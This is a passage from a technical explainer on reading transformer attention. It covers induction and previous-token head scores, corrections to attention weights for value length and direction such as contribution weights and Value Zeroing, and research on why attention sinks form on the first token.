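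Their remedy is to add up only the last few rows, so that nearly every column has the same number of terms. According to *EMS* (2024), this creates the opposite bias, because position encodings give nearby tokens higher scores and the last rows are near the end of the text. *EMS* therefore combines sums over the whole text with sums over a recent window. For eviction, a biased ranking may be good enough, since a method can be judged by the quality of the text the model then generates. But a method's success doesn't show that its column sums measure which tokens a head weights most once position is accounted for.

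### Scores for whole heads

A large model has thousands of heads, so researchers use averages to decide which ones to examine. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined two that are still common. The previous-token score is a head's mean weight from each token to the one just before it, measured on ordinary text. The prefix-matching score is used to find induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", an induction head attends from the second "A" to "B" and makes "B" more likely as the next token.

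To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues put four copies of a sequence of 25 random tokens in a row and averaged the weights from each token to the tokens that had followed it in earlier copies. Random tokens have no grammar or familiar phrases, so common word sequences can't explain why a head attends to the right position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses a similar test, with a score of 1 for an ideal head.

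The maximum of such an average depends on how the weights are combined. A token in the fourth copy has three earlier matches, and even a perfect head's weights on them sum to only 1. Averaging the individual weights over copies two, three and four therefore gives at most 0.5, because the 75 query positions have a total weight of 75 spread over 150 matching pairs. Adding the weights on all matches for each query position before averaging raises the maximum to 1. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports scores of up to 0.98 in Llama-3-8B, which would be impossible under the first calculation with four copies. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies count matches in the same way.

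About 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B had a score of 0.3 or more. The score is a mean, so it doesn't show what such a head does in a typical row. A mean of 0.5 could come from a head that gives the matching position half its attention every time, or from one that gives it all its attention in half the rows and none in the rest. In the second case, the head's attention to the match depends on some condition, which a researcher would want to find. A histogram of the weights on the matching position would distinguish the two cases.

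A mean near 1 narrows down the individual weights more than a mean near 0.5 does. If weights between 0 and 1 average 0.98, at least 80% of them must be 0.9 or more. If they average 0.5, the fraction at or above 0.9 could be anywhere from zero to 55%.

The order of averaging also matters for entropy. Suppose the second head puts all its attention on BOS whenever it doesn't use the match. Its entropy is then zero in every row, but averaging the rows before computing the entropy gives ln 2, the same as for a head that always splits its attention equally between the match and BOS.

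*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, a blog post about a small two-layer model, reports that over many sequences of random tokens, the model's previous-token head on average splits its attention mainly between BOS and the previous token. The current token and the one two places back get about 0.07 each. The model's "look-back-two" head is less sharp. Using position information alone, it gives 0.59 to the token two places back and 0.28 to the previous one. A head with a previous-token score of 0.28 could therefore be attending mainly to a different token.

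Averaging over heads can also produce a pattern that no head has. If one head puts all its attention on BOS and another puts all of it on "Anna", their average is an even split between the two. Comparing heads separately on the same texts is safer, because each head then has the same number of visible positions. Vig and Belinkov make this kind of comparison between one head's attention to nouns and the mean over all heads, which serves as the baseline.

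### What a score can miss

Prefix matching on random tokens shows what a head does when induction is the only useful thing it can do, as the LessWrong post *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out. The post notes that some induction heads also track words across translations, which can't be deduced from their scores on random tokens. It adds that two heads known for copying names in a sentence-completion task rank in the top 10% for both copying and prefix matching. A high score is good evidence that a head can perform induction, but not that induction is its main function on ordinary text.

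Luger and colleagues measure induction on ordinary text instead. Their induction score is the mean weight on pairs of positions that fit the literal pattern, where the same token has occurred before. The score misses what they call fuzzy induction, in which a head matches something more general than the token. The head that matches rhymes does this, and they found others that match words across languages, pair opposites, or match "aunt" with "uncle". In Claude Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers are fuzzier, so comparing scores across layers would understate how much induction the middle-layer heads do.

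The head that links "776" to "1" shows how much the choice of texts matters. Researchers had previously studied its attention between line breaks. The head uses this attention, with help from character-counting heads in the previous layer, to compute the width of the current line. When Luger and colleagues examined examples of the head's attention in a broad collection of texts, most involved split years, split words or line breaks. They plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, and the behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. They use such plots only to suggest hypotheses, because a direction with a lot of variation needn't affect the scores, but they are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated.

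Any average for this head depends on how often each behaviour occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token when completing a split word or year, and 0 otherwise. Its previous-token score would be 0.045 on a text where 5% of tokens complete a split word or year, and 0.27 on a technical text where 30% do, even though the head follows the same rule in both. Its attention between line breaks would hardly affect either score, because the earlier line break is usually many tokens away.

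A head that responds to varied texts doesn't necessarily have several behaviours. Luger and colleagues also examined a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, and none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The same kind of plot showed one continuous cloud. Their best guess is that the head has a single, more general function, which is to find the content the model is about to repeat. But they haven't surveyed the head systematically, and they say they lack a description precise enough to test.

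Even within one behaviour, an average can hide an exception, such as the line-width head's cutoff at the year 1986. If the weight were 0.9 for the 987 years from 1000 to 1986 and 0.1 for the 13 from 1987 to 1999, the average over all 1,000 years would be 0.89.

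## Is a share of the attention a share of the head's output?

A token's share of the attention equals its share of the head's output only if the projected values are alike in length and direction. In the running example, BOS gets 61% of the attention from "Ben", but its projected value is short and points away from the output, so it shortens the output slightly. "Anna" gets 22% of the attention and contributes slightly more than the output's full length. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several ways to correct the weights, first for the length of the projected values and then for their direction.

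### Correcting for length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiplied each weight by the length of the vector that it scales:

n_ij = a_ij |v_j|

The bars stand for ordinary (Euclidean) length, also called the norm. BOS gets 0.610 × 0.2 = 0.122, and "Anna" gets 0.225 × 3 = 0.674. With 0.083 for "met" and 0.117 for "Ben", the total is 0.995. The norm-weighted shares are therefore 12% for BOS, 68% for "Anna", 8% for "met" and 12% for "Ben", so "Anna" has the largest share instead of BOS.

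Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. BERT has no causal mask, and its input includes special tokens, such as a separator at the end of each passage. Earlier work had found that many heads gave the separator very large weights, although changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions. One explanation was that a head attends to the separator as a no-op when the text contains nothing relevant to the head's function. On 992 extracts from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's projected values tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The short values largely offset the large weights, so the separator contributed little to the output despite its large share of the attention.

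The lengths also varied more generally, with a standard deviation of 22% of the mean in a typical BERT head and a range of 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable head. Common words had shorter projected values than rare ones (the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its length was 0.75), but their attention weights were almost unrelated to how common they were. The weights alone therefore don't show that BERT discounts common words. In a German-to-English transformer, norm-weighted attention also matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

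A token that gets little attention can also contribute a lot to the output. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found that tokens with little attention in GPT-2 could have very long value vectors. In their example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much to the sum as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

Norm-weighted shares don't add up across positions as attention shares do. "Met" and "Ben" have 20% between them, but their vectors partly cancel. Together they add (0.083, 0), a vector no longer than the one "met" adds alone.

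Even a correctly measured share of the head's output may be a small share of the position's resulting vector, because the head adds its output to a vector already in the residual stream. The same group's follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), included that existing vector and the rescaling that follows the addition. In the follow-up's BERT-type models, other positions contributed considerably less than half of the result, whereas an earlier method had assumed that attention and the existing vector count equally.

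### Correcting for direction

Two vectors of the same length can do very different things to a sum, depending on where they point. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measured how close each position's vector comes to the output. Write t_j for the weight times the projected value, the last column of the worked example. The score is

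max(0, |o|₁ − |o − t_j|₁)

and dividing by the total of all the scores turns it into a share. The subscript 1 means that the length is the sum of the absolute entries, known as Manhattan length. Ferrando and colleagues chose it because a few entries in these vectors are extremely large, and squaring them would let them dominate the result. Their full method also includes all the heads in the layer, the vector already in the residual stream and the rescaling.

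For the example head alone, the output is (0.634, 0) and the vector from "Anna" is (0.674, 0). The distance between them is 0.039, which gives "Anna" a score of 0.595. The vectors from the other three positions are at least as far from the output as a vector of zeros is, so they score zero and "Anna" gets 100%.

Ferrando and colleagues compared distance with length on three BERT-type models and four datasets, using Euclidean distance so that the way length is measured wouldn't affect the comparison. They removed the words that each measure ranked highest and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. It fell further with distance in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on short movie reviews, the average fall was 0.30 with distance and 0.13 with norm-weighted attention. They ranked the words by multiplying the measures through all the layers, so this is evidence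 about explanations of whole models and only indirectly about a single head.

Cunningham and Cirone object that a distance doesn't show whether a vector reinforces the output or works against it. In the example, BOS shortens the output, "met" pushes it sideways and "Ben" lengthens it, but all three score zero. A very large contribution can also score zero. If one position supplies twice the final output and the others cancel half of that, its vector is as far from the output as the zero vector is, so it scores zero.

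Contribution weights, which Cunningham and Cirone proposed in 2026, measure how far each position's vector extends along the output:

c_ij = (a_ij v_j · o_i) / |o_i|² = a_ij × (|v_j| / |o_i|) × cos(o_i, v_j)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A contribution weight is therefore the product of an attention weight, a relative length and an alignment. Contribution weights sum to 1 because the vectors a_ij v_j add up to o_i, and o_i · o_i divided by |o_i|² is 1. Individual weights can still be negative or exceed 1.

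In the example the output points along the first axis, so only the first entries count. Dividing −0.122, 0.674, 0 and 0.083 by 0.634 gives −19%, 106%, 0% and 13%.

| Measure | BOS | Anna | met | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share | 61% | 22% | 8% | 8% |
| Norm-weighted share | 12% | 68% | 8% | 12% |
| Distance-based share | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Contribution weight | −19% | 106% | 0% | 13% |

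Contribution weights can be added across positions. "Met" and "Ben" together get 13%, which is exactly the contribution of their combined vector. But "Anna" has a contribution of 106%, meaning that it alone would have produced a slightly longer output than the head did, so a contribution can't be read as a share of a fixed whole.

By the same formula, a position's contribution weight equals its attention weight exactly when its projected value extends as far in the output's direction as the output itself does. If every position meets this condition, attention shares can be read as shares of the output, and moving attention from one position to another leaves the output's length in that direction unchanged.

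### Do contribution weights identify the tokens that matter?

Cunningham and Cirone tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B), using mathematics problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens. In each head, they scored each token by its average over all the query positions that could attend to it. They then set the projected values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, so that each change carried through to the layers above.

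Cunningham and Cirone measured the change in perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. With a good ranking, removing the top-ranked tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should raise it very little. They compared four rankings: attention weight, attention weight times value length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. Attention weight did worst. Including value length helped, dividing by the output's length helped slightly more, and including direction, as the contribution weight does, brought the largest improvement. The order was broadly the same for all four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, they also measured accuracy on question-answering and reasoning tasks while removing the bottom-ranked tokens. The model kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when they ranked tokens by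 contribution weight.

Setting a value to zero removes a_ij v_j from the head's output, so norm-weighted attention gives the exact size of the change. Contribution weights predicted the damage better, which suggests that the models are more sensitive to changes along the direction of the layer's output than to perpendicular changes of the same size. Because the ranking used absolute values, the test can't show whether the signs are informative.

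The main test also left out attention sinks, which Cunningham and Cirone identified as tokens whose vectors point in almost exactly the same direction as the BOS token's. In an appendix, they allowed sinks to be removed too. The models then collapsed immediately when the tokens with the most attention were removed, but deteriorated gradually when those with the largest contribution weights were removed. Cunningham and Cirone interpret the collapse as a failure of attention weights, because the tokens ranked as most critical carried no meaning. But by the test's own criterion, a measure is better if removing its top-ranked tokens does more damage, so attention weights did better in this comparison. The evidence therefore favours contribution weights only for ranking tokens that are not sinks.

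They also calculated the percentage of variance in contribution weights that each factor explains. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on educational web pages. Length and alignment are measured relative to the output of the whole layer.

| Factors | All tokens | First token only | All except the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.5% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Attention weight × relative length | 48.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
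| Attention weight × alignment | 30.5% | 61.1% | 83.4% |

A contribution weight is by definition the product of these three factors, so together they would explain 100% of the variance. The percentages show how much is lost by leaving a factor out, but they can't show that contribution weights measure anything important. Attention weight alone is a very poor substitute for the contribution when the first token is included, and it still leaves more than half the variance unexplained when that token is excluded.

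Correcting for length helps more than correcting for alignment over all tokens, but alignment helps more once the first token is excluded. This is probably because the first token combines very large weights with short value vectors, which a correction for length fixes directly. In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token received 63% of the attention on average but supplied 24% of the layer's output. For a researcher who is studying the remaining tokens and can make only one correction, alignment is the better choice.

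*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) shows the role of the values more directly, through an experiment on a single head that works against the correct answer on two tasks in which the model must infer a rule from examples. Shuffling the values that the head's attention weights multiply, while keeping the weights fixed, sharply reduced this effect. The study also found that attention to formatting tokens could be greater even when the contribution came mostly from the content.

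### What happens when a position is removed?

"Met" has a contribution weight of zero, but the head's output would change without it. "Met" adds 0.083 to the second entry of the output, and "Ben" subtracts the same amount. If we set the projected value of "met" to zero, the output changes from (0.634, 0) to (0.634, −0.083), which points about 7 degrees away from the original direction. A later layer that depends on the second entry would receive a different number. The contribution weight doesn't reflect this change because it measures only along the direction of the original output.

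*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) directly measures the effect of removing one token's value vectors, using a method called Value Zeroing. The method sets them to zero in every head of a layer, keeps the queries and keys so that the attention weights don't change, and compares the layer's new output with the old one.

Each test sentence had one word that determined the grammatical form of another, such as the plural "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". In BERT, attention weights identified this word less well than random scores did. Norm-weighted attention was much better, and Value Zeroing was the best of the measures the study compared.

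Value Zeroing uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the old and new outputs. If we applied it to the example head alone, removing BOS would count as no change, because the output would grow from 0.634 to 0.756 without changing direction. Contribution weights do reflect how BOS shortens the output, but they miss the sideways push of "met", which cosine distance detects.

Another way to remove a position is to mask it, so that the remaining weights grow to fill the total. Deleting a position from the KV cache has the same effect. The remaining vectors add up to o_i − a_ij v_j, and dividing by 1 − a_ij restores the total weight to one. Subtracting the result from the original output gives

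change = a_ij / (1 − a_ij) × (v_j − o_i)

*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) and *DropKV* (2026) both derive this formula. *CAOTE* (2025) also chooses which positions to delete by how much deleting them changes the output. Bilal and colleagues point out that a position matters in this sense only if its weight is non-negligible and its value differs from the current output.

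The two kinds of removal give different rankings in the example. The table lists the length of the change in the output. The original output had length 0.634.

| Removal | BOS | Anna | met | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value set to zero, weights kept | 0.122 | 0.674 | 0.083 | 0.117 |
| Position deleted, weights rescaled | 1.306 | 0.685 | 0.107 | 0.096 |

The first row shows norm-weighted attention before it is converted into shares. In the second row, BOS has by far the largest value. Removing BOS spreads its 61% of the attention over the other three positions and triples the length of the output to 1.940. BOS affects the output mainly by keeping weight away from "Anna", and its large attention share reflects this better than its contribution weight of −19% does.

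Another advantage of deleting a position is that the result stays the same if we add the same vector to all the projected values, because the deletion formula contains only the difference between v_j and o_i. Contribution weights can change. If we add (10, 0) to all four projected values, the contribution weights go from −19%, 106%, 0% and 13% to 56%, 27%, 8% and 9%, which is close to the attention shares, even though the head's output has only shifted by a constant that any later layer could subtract.

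A researcher therefore has to decide what "without this position" means before choosing a measure. Keeping the weights and removing the value makes sense for finding what the head copied from "Anna". Finding what the head would have done without access to "Anna" also requires letting the weights adjust.

### One head or the whole layer

The percentages also depend on which output they are measured against. Cunningham and Cirone define contribution weights in two ways. Within a head, o_i is that head's output, and the contribution weights of its key positions sum to one. Across heads, o_i is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, and the weights of all pairs of a head and a position sum to one.

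Suppose the example head shares its layer with one other head, which writes (0, 2) at the position of "Ben". Their combined output is (0.634, 2), and the example head supplies only 9% of it.

| Contribution weight | BOS | Anna | met | Ben | Total for this head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the head | −19% | 106% | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| Across both heads | −1.8% | 9.7% | 3.8% | −2.6% | 9.1% |

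"Met" now makes a positive contribution and "Ben" a negative one, although nothing inside the head has changed. The combined output points mostly along the second axis, where "met" adds a positive amount and "Ben" a negative one. So a statement like "this token works against the output" should specify which output it means.

Percentages within a head become extreme when its values nearly cancel. If the projected value of BOS were (−1, 0) instead of (−0.2, 0), the head's output would shrink to (0.146, 0), and the contribution weights would be −418%, 462%, 0% and 57%. Averages over many rows could then depend mostly on rows where the head's output is close to zero. Contribution weights across heads are less prone to this problem, because they are large only when a head's contributions are large compared with the output of the whole layer. They are suited to finding which head and token a layer's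 output came from, while weights within a head are more useful for studying what that head does.

Heads can also cancel each other. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) studies language models that receive speech as input. It looks for pairs of heads in the same layer that write in opposite directions. If the second head's projected values are roughly −λ times those of the first, for some positive number λ, the pair acts like a single head with the effective weight

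a_ij (first head) − λ a_ij (second head)

Suppose λ is 1 and both heads put 60% of their attention on the same position. Their contributions from that position cancel, and neither attention pattern would show it. If the first head puts 30% on a second position and the other head puts 10% there, the effective weight on that position is 20%. Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are not shares. This description depends on how closely the two sets of values oppose each other, and the study treats that opposition as approximate.

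### Could a model make its weights directly readable?

One could also design the head so that its weights need less correction afterwards. Bricken and Pehlevan propose rescaling every value vector to a length of one before the head mixes them. They trained one GPT-2 model with this change and one without, and found that the two performed almost identically in training. Nakanishi's design, mentioned earlier, also gives all value vectors the same length. The rescaling has to be part of training, because applying it to a finished model would change what the model computes.

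Bricken and Pehlevan argue that the weights can then be read in the natural way. This is true for the lengths of the value vectors, but the head still multiplies each value by its fourth matrix, which may stretch some directions more than others, so the projected values could still differ in length.

Even if the projected values had the same length, their directions would differ. Suppose we rescale the four projected values in the example to a length of one and keep the attention weights. The norm-weighted shares then equal the attention shares of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. But the values for BOS and "Anna" still point in opposite directions, and BOS now outweighs "Anna", so the output becomes (−0.327, 0.024). The contribution weights are 185% for BOS, −68% for "Anna", 2% for "met" and −19% for "Ben". A reader of the attention pattern would be right that BOS contributes most, but couldn't tell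 that "Anna", which gets 22% of the attention, contributes negatively to the output.

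## Why does the first token so often get the largest share?

BOS gets the largest share in the running example, and the first token often does in real models too. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Meta's LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Researchers call a position an attention sink if it receives a large share from many query positions regardless of the text.

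*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces reports of heavy attention to the first token back to 2019, when Vig and Belinkov called it "null attention" and researchers studying BERT described a similar "no-op". Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, in work on generating very long texts. When they kept only the most recent tokens in the KV cache, the output deteriorated badly, but keeping the first few tokens as well made generation stable again. The model therefore depended on a token that received much of the attention despite having almost no meaning.

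### How common are sinks?

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measure this pattern with a sink rate, the proportion of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. They average each head's weight over all query positions in a text, including the first.

They found no principled way to choose the threshold. They settled on 0.3 because it was fairly strict and made the result less sensitive to the length of the text, and they fixed that length at 64 tokens. Length matters because early rows cover few positions. A head that always splits its attention evenly would average 0.07 on the first token over 64 tokens, well below the threshold, but over 8 tokens it would average 0.34 and count as a sink head.

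The threshold matters at least as much. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 99% for Llama 3 8B with a threshold of 0.3. Barbero and colleagues measured 46% for the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B with a threshold of 0.8. The two models are similar, so the stricter threshold probably explains most of the difference.

Barbero and colleagues report two figures for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in that family, that are easy to confuse because both are about 80%. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention falls on BOS. Separately, 78.3% of the model's 16,128 heads form strong sinks, again with a threshold of 0.8. They give detailed results only for the second figure. Neither figure implies the other. If 78.3% of heads give BOS more than 0.8 of their attention on average and the rest give it less, the average over all heads could be anywhere between 63% and 96%.

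### What is special about the first position?

The first position is the only one that every query position can attend to. Because it can attend only to itself, its key and value in each head don't depend on the rest of the text. If every text begins with BOS, this key and value are constants that the model can learn to rely on.

Gu and colleagues studied how the first token gets such high scores in Llama 3 8B. A score depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle between them. The first token's keys are unusually short, which should lower its scores, but the other tokens' queries point in nearly the same direction as these keys. The small angle more than makes up for the short length.

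The meaning of the first token seems to matter little. When Gu and colleagues replaced normal text with random tokens, the sink rate in Llama 3 8B fell only from 99% to 91%. The sink rate fell to zero when they repeated a single token throughout the text. Llama's position encoding reflects only the distance between tokens, so every position in such a text ends up with the same vector in the residual stream, and nothing distinguishes the first.

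Training can also put the sink elsewhere. In small models that Gu and colleagues trained with random tokens in the first two positions, the sink moved to the second position. When they always put the same token in the second or third position, the sink formed there.

Barbero and colleagues tested the role of BOS by training models with about 120 million parameters. One model was trained with BOS at the start of every sequence and had a sink rate of 91%. Removing BOS from its input reduced the sink rate to 0.05% and raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. Another model, trained without a fixed first token, formed sinks on whatever token came first in 65% of its heads, and it predicted as well as the first model did with BOS. So a model can form sinks without BOS, but it can depend heavily on BOS if it has learned to use it.

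### A way to do nothing

The most common explanation, the no-op account, is also used to explain attention to BERT's separator token. When a head has nothing useful to add, its attention weights must still sum to one, so it puts nearly all the weight on a position whose projected value vector is short.

Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. Among the tokens they plotted, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and a very small one otherwise. This is the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" from the discussion of competition between keys, with BOS as B.

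Gu and colleagues tested the no-op account more directly by training small language models in which every head had one extra slot to attend to. The slot had a learned key, and its value was fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. In these models, 73% of heads had a sink on the slot and none had one on the first token, while prediction error was practically unchanged. They then trained models with progressively longer vectors as the slot's fixed value. With the longest version of one such vector, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the slot, and 26% had one on the first token. The slot attracted attention as long as attending to it barely changed the output, as the no-op account predicts.

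### When is a sink unavoidable?

In March 2026, Yuval Ran-Milo proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that sinks are necessary for one simple task. For other tasks, a model might be able to do nothing without a sink, for example if its projected values cancel. Training could then favour sinks even though equally good solutions exist without them.

Each text in the task starts with BOS, and one randomly chosen later position holds a trigger. The vector at each position has three entries that mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, followed by at least two content entries. The content is random, except at BOS, where it is zero. At the trigger, the head must output the average of all the vectors after BOS, up to and including the trigger's. At every other position it must output zero.

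The theorem covers models with one layer and one softmax head. Let η be the model's largest error over all possible texts and positions. For any small numbers ε and δ, there is an η small enough that every model with an error of at most η satisfies

a_i1 ≥ 1 − ε

at all non-trigger positions i, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the random texts. A sufficiently accurate model therefore puts almost all its weight on BOS wherever it has to output zero.

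The proof first deals with positions before the trigger:

1. The first position attends only to itself, so its output is the projected value of BOS. The correct output is zero, so this value has a length of at most η.
2. Now take BOS followed by one ordinary token z. The output at z must also be within η of zero, and BOS supplies at most η, so the weight on z times its projected value has a length of at most 2η. There is no third token whose value could cancel it. In a longer text, additional keys can only reduce the weight on z, so its part of the output stays small. (If a different position attends to z, the same reasoning gives 4η.)
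3. Suppose that some models leave a fixed amount of weight off BOS even as η shrinks towards zero. Some ordinary token then gets at least a fixed weight γ, so its projected value can't be longer than 4η/γ, which also shrinks towards zero.
4. This happens for a sizeable fraction of the random contents. Among these tokens there must be two, z and z′, that differ by a fixed amount in one content entry and agree in all the others. Put each of them between BOS and the same trigger t. The correct outputs at the trigger are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, which differ by a fixed amount. But BOS, z and z′ all have projected values close to zero, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of the trigger's projected value. With at least two content entries to choose from, z and z′ can be chosen so that part of the difference between the correct outputs is perpendicular to that value. No multiple of the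 trigger's value can supply the perpendicular part, so the error can't shrink to zero.

The head's output at the trigger depends on the ordinary tokens' values, so those values can't be zero, and so at every other position the head has to put its attention weight elsewhere.

The proof needs one more step for positions after the trigger. When the trigger comes right after BOS, the correct output is the trigger's own vector, so the trigger's projected value can't be short. Later positions must output zero, so they must give the trigger very little weight. Ran-Milo then moves the trigger to the end of the text, which puts these positions before it. Removing the trigger's key can only increase their weights on the other tokens, so any large weight on ordinary tokens would remain large, which the first part of the proof rules out.

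The result is much weaker for models with several layers. If the trigger is at position 3 or later, then with high probability an accurate model must have a sink in at least one layer and at one non-trigger position. The theorem doesn't determine which layer or position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer put almost no weight on BOS, while others formed clear sinks.

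The result depends on softmax. Ran-Milo constructs a head that solves the task perfectly and never attends to BOS. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and then divides each value by the number of visible positions other than BOS. At the trigger, every position except BOS gets a score of 1, so the output is exactly the required average. When the head computes an output for any other position, all the scores are zero, so the weights and the output are zero too. Because these weights don't have to sum to one, the head can output zero without using a sink.

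The task shows that the need to switch off is enough to force a sink in a single softmax head, whatever the training method, but not that this need produces the sinks in Llama or Gemma. The models in the theorems have no residual stream and no MLPs, and the theorems require the output to be almost exactly zero on every possible text. A head in a language model can function with an output that is only roughly zero, and later layers may cancel or not use what it adds. The task also provides only one constant token, so it can't explain why sinks would form at the first position rather than another stable one. But Gu and colleagues found that small language models trained with sigmoid attention formed almost no sinks if the weights were free to have any total, while 30% of heads had sinks when the weights had to sum to one. This suggests that the sum-to-one rule has a similar effect in models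 that predict real text.

### Slowing the spread of information

The no-op account concerns individual heads, while Barbero and colleagues explain why so many heads in a deep model would stay inactive. They argue that too much mixing of information between positions would harm the model. Each head that copies information from one position to another makes the positions' vectors more alike. After many layers, or over a very long text, the model may be unable to distinguish some positions.

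They support this with a bound on how much a small change to token i can affect position j after the last layer:

effect ≤ C × (sum over all routes from i to j of the product of the weights along the route)

A route passes through one position per layer. The weight at each step sums the attention weights across all heads and includes an allowance for information that stays in place in the residual stream. C depends on the model's depth and its other parameters. Attention to BOS leaves less weight for routes between other tokens. If sinks reduce the weight between two ordinary tokens from 0.2 to 0.02, a route that changes position twice contributes 100 times less to the bound. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes the scores. An upper bound can also fall even if the actual effect does not.

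Barbero and colleagues therefore also measured the effect in Gemma 7B. In a paragraph about Shakespeare, they changed "greatest writer" to "best writer", which kept the number of tokens the same. The change had a limited effect on the vectors at other positions when BOS was in place, but the effect spread much further when BOS was removed. They expected this result, but the test changed only one word in one prompt, and removing BOS may do more than increase mixing. In their own small model, removing a BOS that had always been present nearly tripled the loss. A badly disrupted model might react strongly to small changes for other reasons.

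Their account also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts and in larger models. The first prediction held when they trained small models on the same total number of tokens. Models that saw only 128 tokens at a time formed practically no sinks, while those that saw longer sequences formed many. For the second, they found that the proportion of strong sink heads rose from 46% in Llama 3.1 8B to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. But when Gu and colleagues compared five model families at the lower threshold, the sink rate tended to increase with size in only one.

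This explanation is compatible with the no-op account, because a head that attends to BOS and adds almost nothing also isn't mixing information. Evidence for less mixing is therefore hard to separate from evidence for inactive heads.

### Suppression

Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B while the model read 128 web texts. The model's predictions got steadily worse, which suggests that the first token's value is not just a harmless placeholder.

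Cunningham and Cirone also found that the first token's projected values tend to point away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The other tokens' values have an average cosine of about +0.2 with each other. They propose that a head's many small weights on ordinary tokens add up to an unwanted push in the direction these values share, and that the sink actively suppresses information because its value counteracts this push.

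Their formula for the length of a head's output shows how this works. Let a be the share of the sink, v its projected value, and w the weighted average of the other projected values after their weights have been rescaled to sum to one. Then

|o|² = a²|v|² + 2a(1 − a)(v · w) + (1 − a)²|w|²

Suppose v has length 0.2, w has length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.2. Then v · w is −0.04.

| Share of the sink | Output length | Output length if v were zero |
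|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.230 | 0.200 |
| 0.93 | 0.185 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 |

The output is shortest, at 0.185, when the sink gets 93% of the attention. Above that share, the sink's own value adds more than it cancels, so a head with 100% of its attention on the sink has a slightly longer output than one with 93%. Cunningham and Cirone found the same kind of minimum, at a share below 100%, when they plotted output length against sink share for a head in Llama 3.1 8B.

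In the last column, however, where the sink's share is 0.93, the output is more than twice as long as it would be if the sink's value were zero. At that share, an opposing value is worse than a zero value at keeping the output short, but it does change the output's direction. In this example, it reduces the part of the output that points along w from 0.07 to about 0.03 and adds a perpendicular part of about 0.18. Cunningham and Cirone show a similar effect in a head of the real model. With the sink's value set to zero, the head's short outputs all pointed roughly in the direction that the ordinary values share, which they didn't do with the original value in place.

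The shrinking experiment shows that the first token's value matters to the model, but not that it matters because it opposes the others. When a head attends to BOS, it adds nearly the same vector each time, and later layers may have learned to depend on that vector. Shrinking it would then hurt the predictions whichever way it pointed. Rotating the value while keeping its length would help distinguish between the two explanations.

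### One visual pattern, two mechanisms

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, argue that sinks can work in two ways, both of which appear as one dark column in an attention pattern. In a no-op, the sink's value is close to zero, and the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast, the sink's value has a normal length, and the head adds roughly the same vector at many positions.

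They define a sink by its weights alone and assume nothing about its function. But Su and colleagues include low information content in their definition, which makes it harder to ask whether a sink carries information, because a position that did would not count as a sink.

Two measurements distinguish the mechanisms. The first is the length of the sink's value. Suppose that the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, no value is longer than V, and the output is no longer than δ. The sink's value then can't be longer than

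(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

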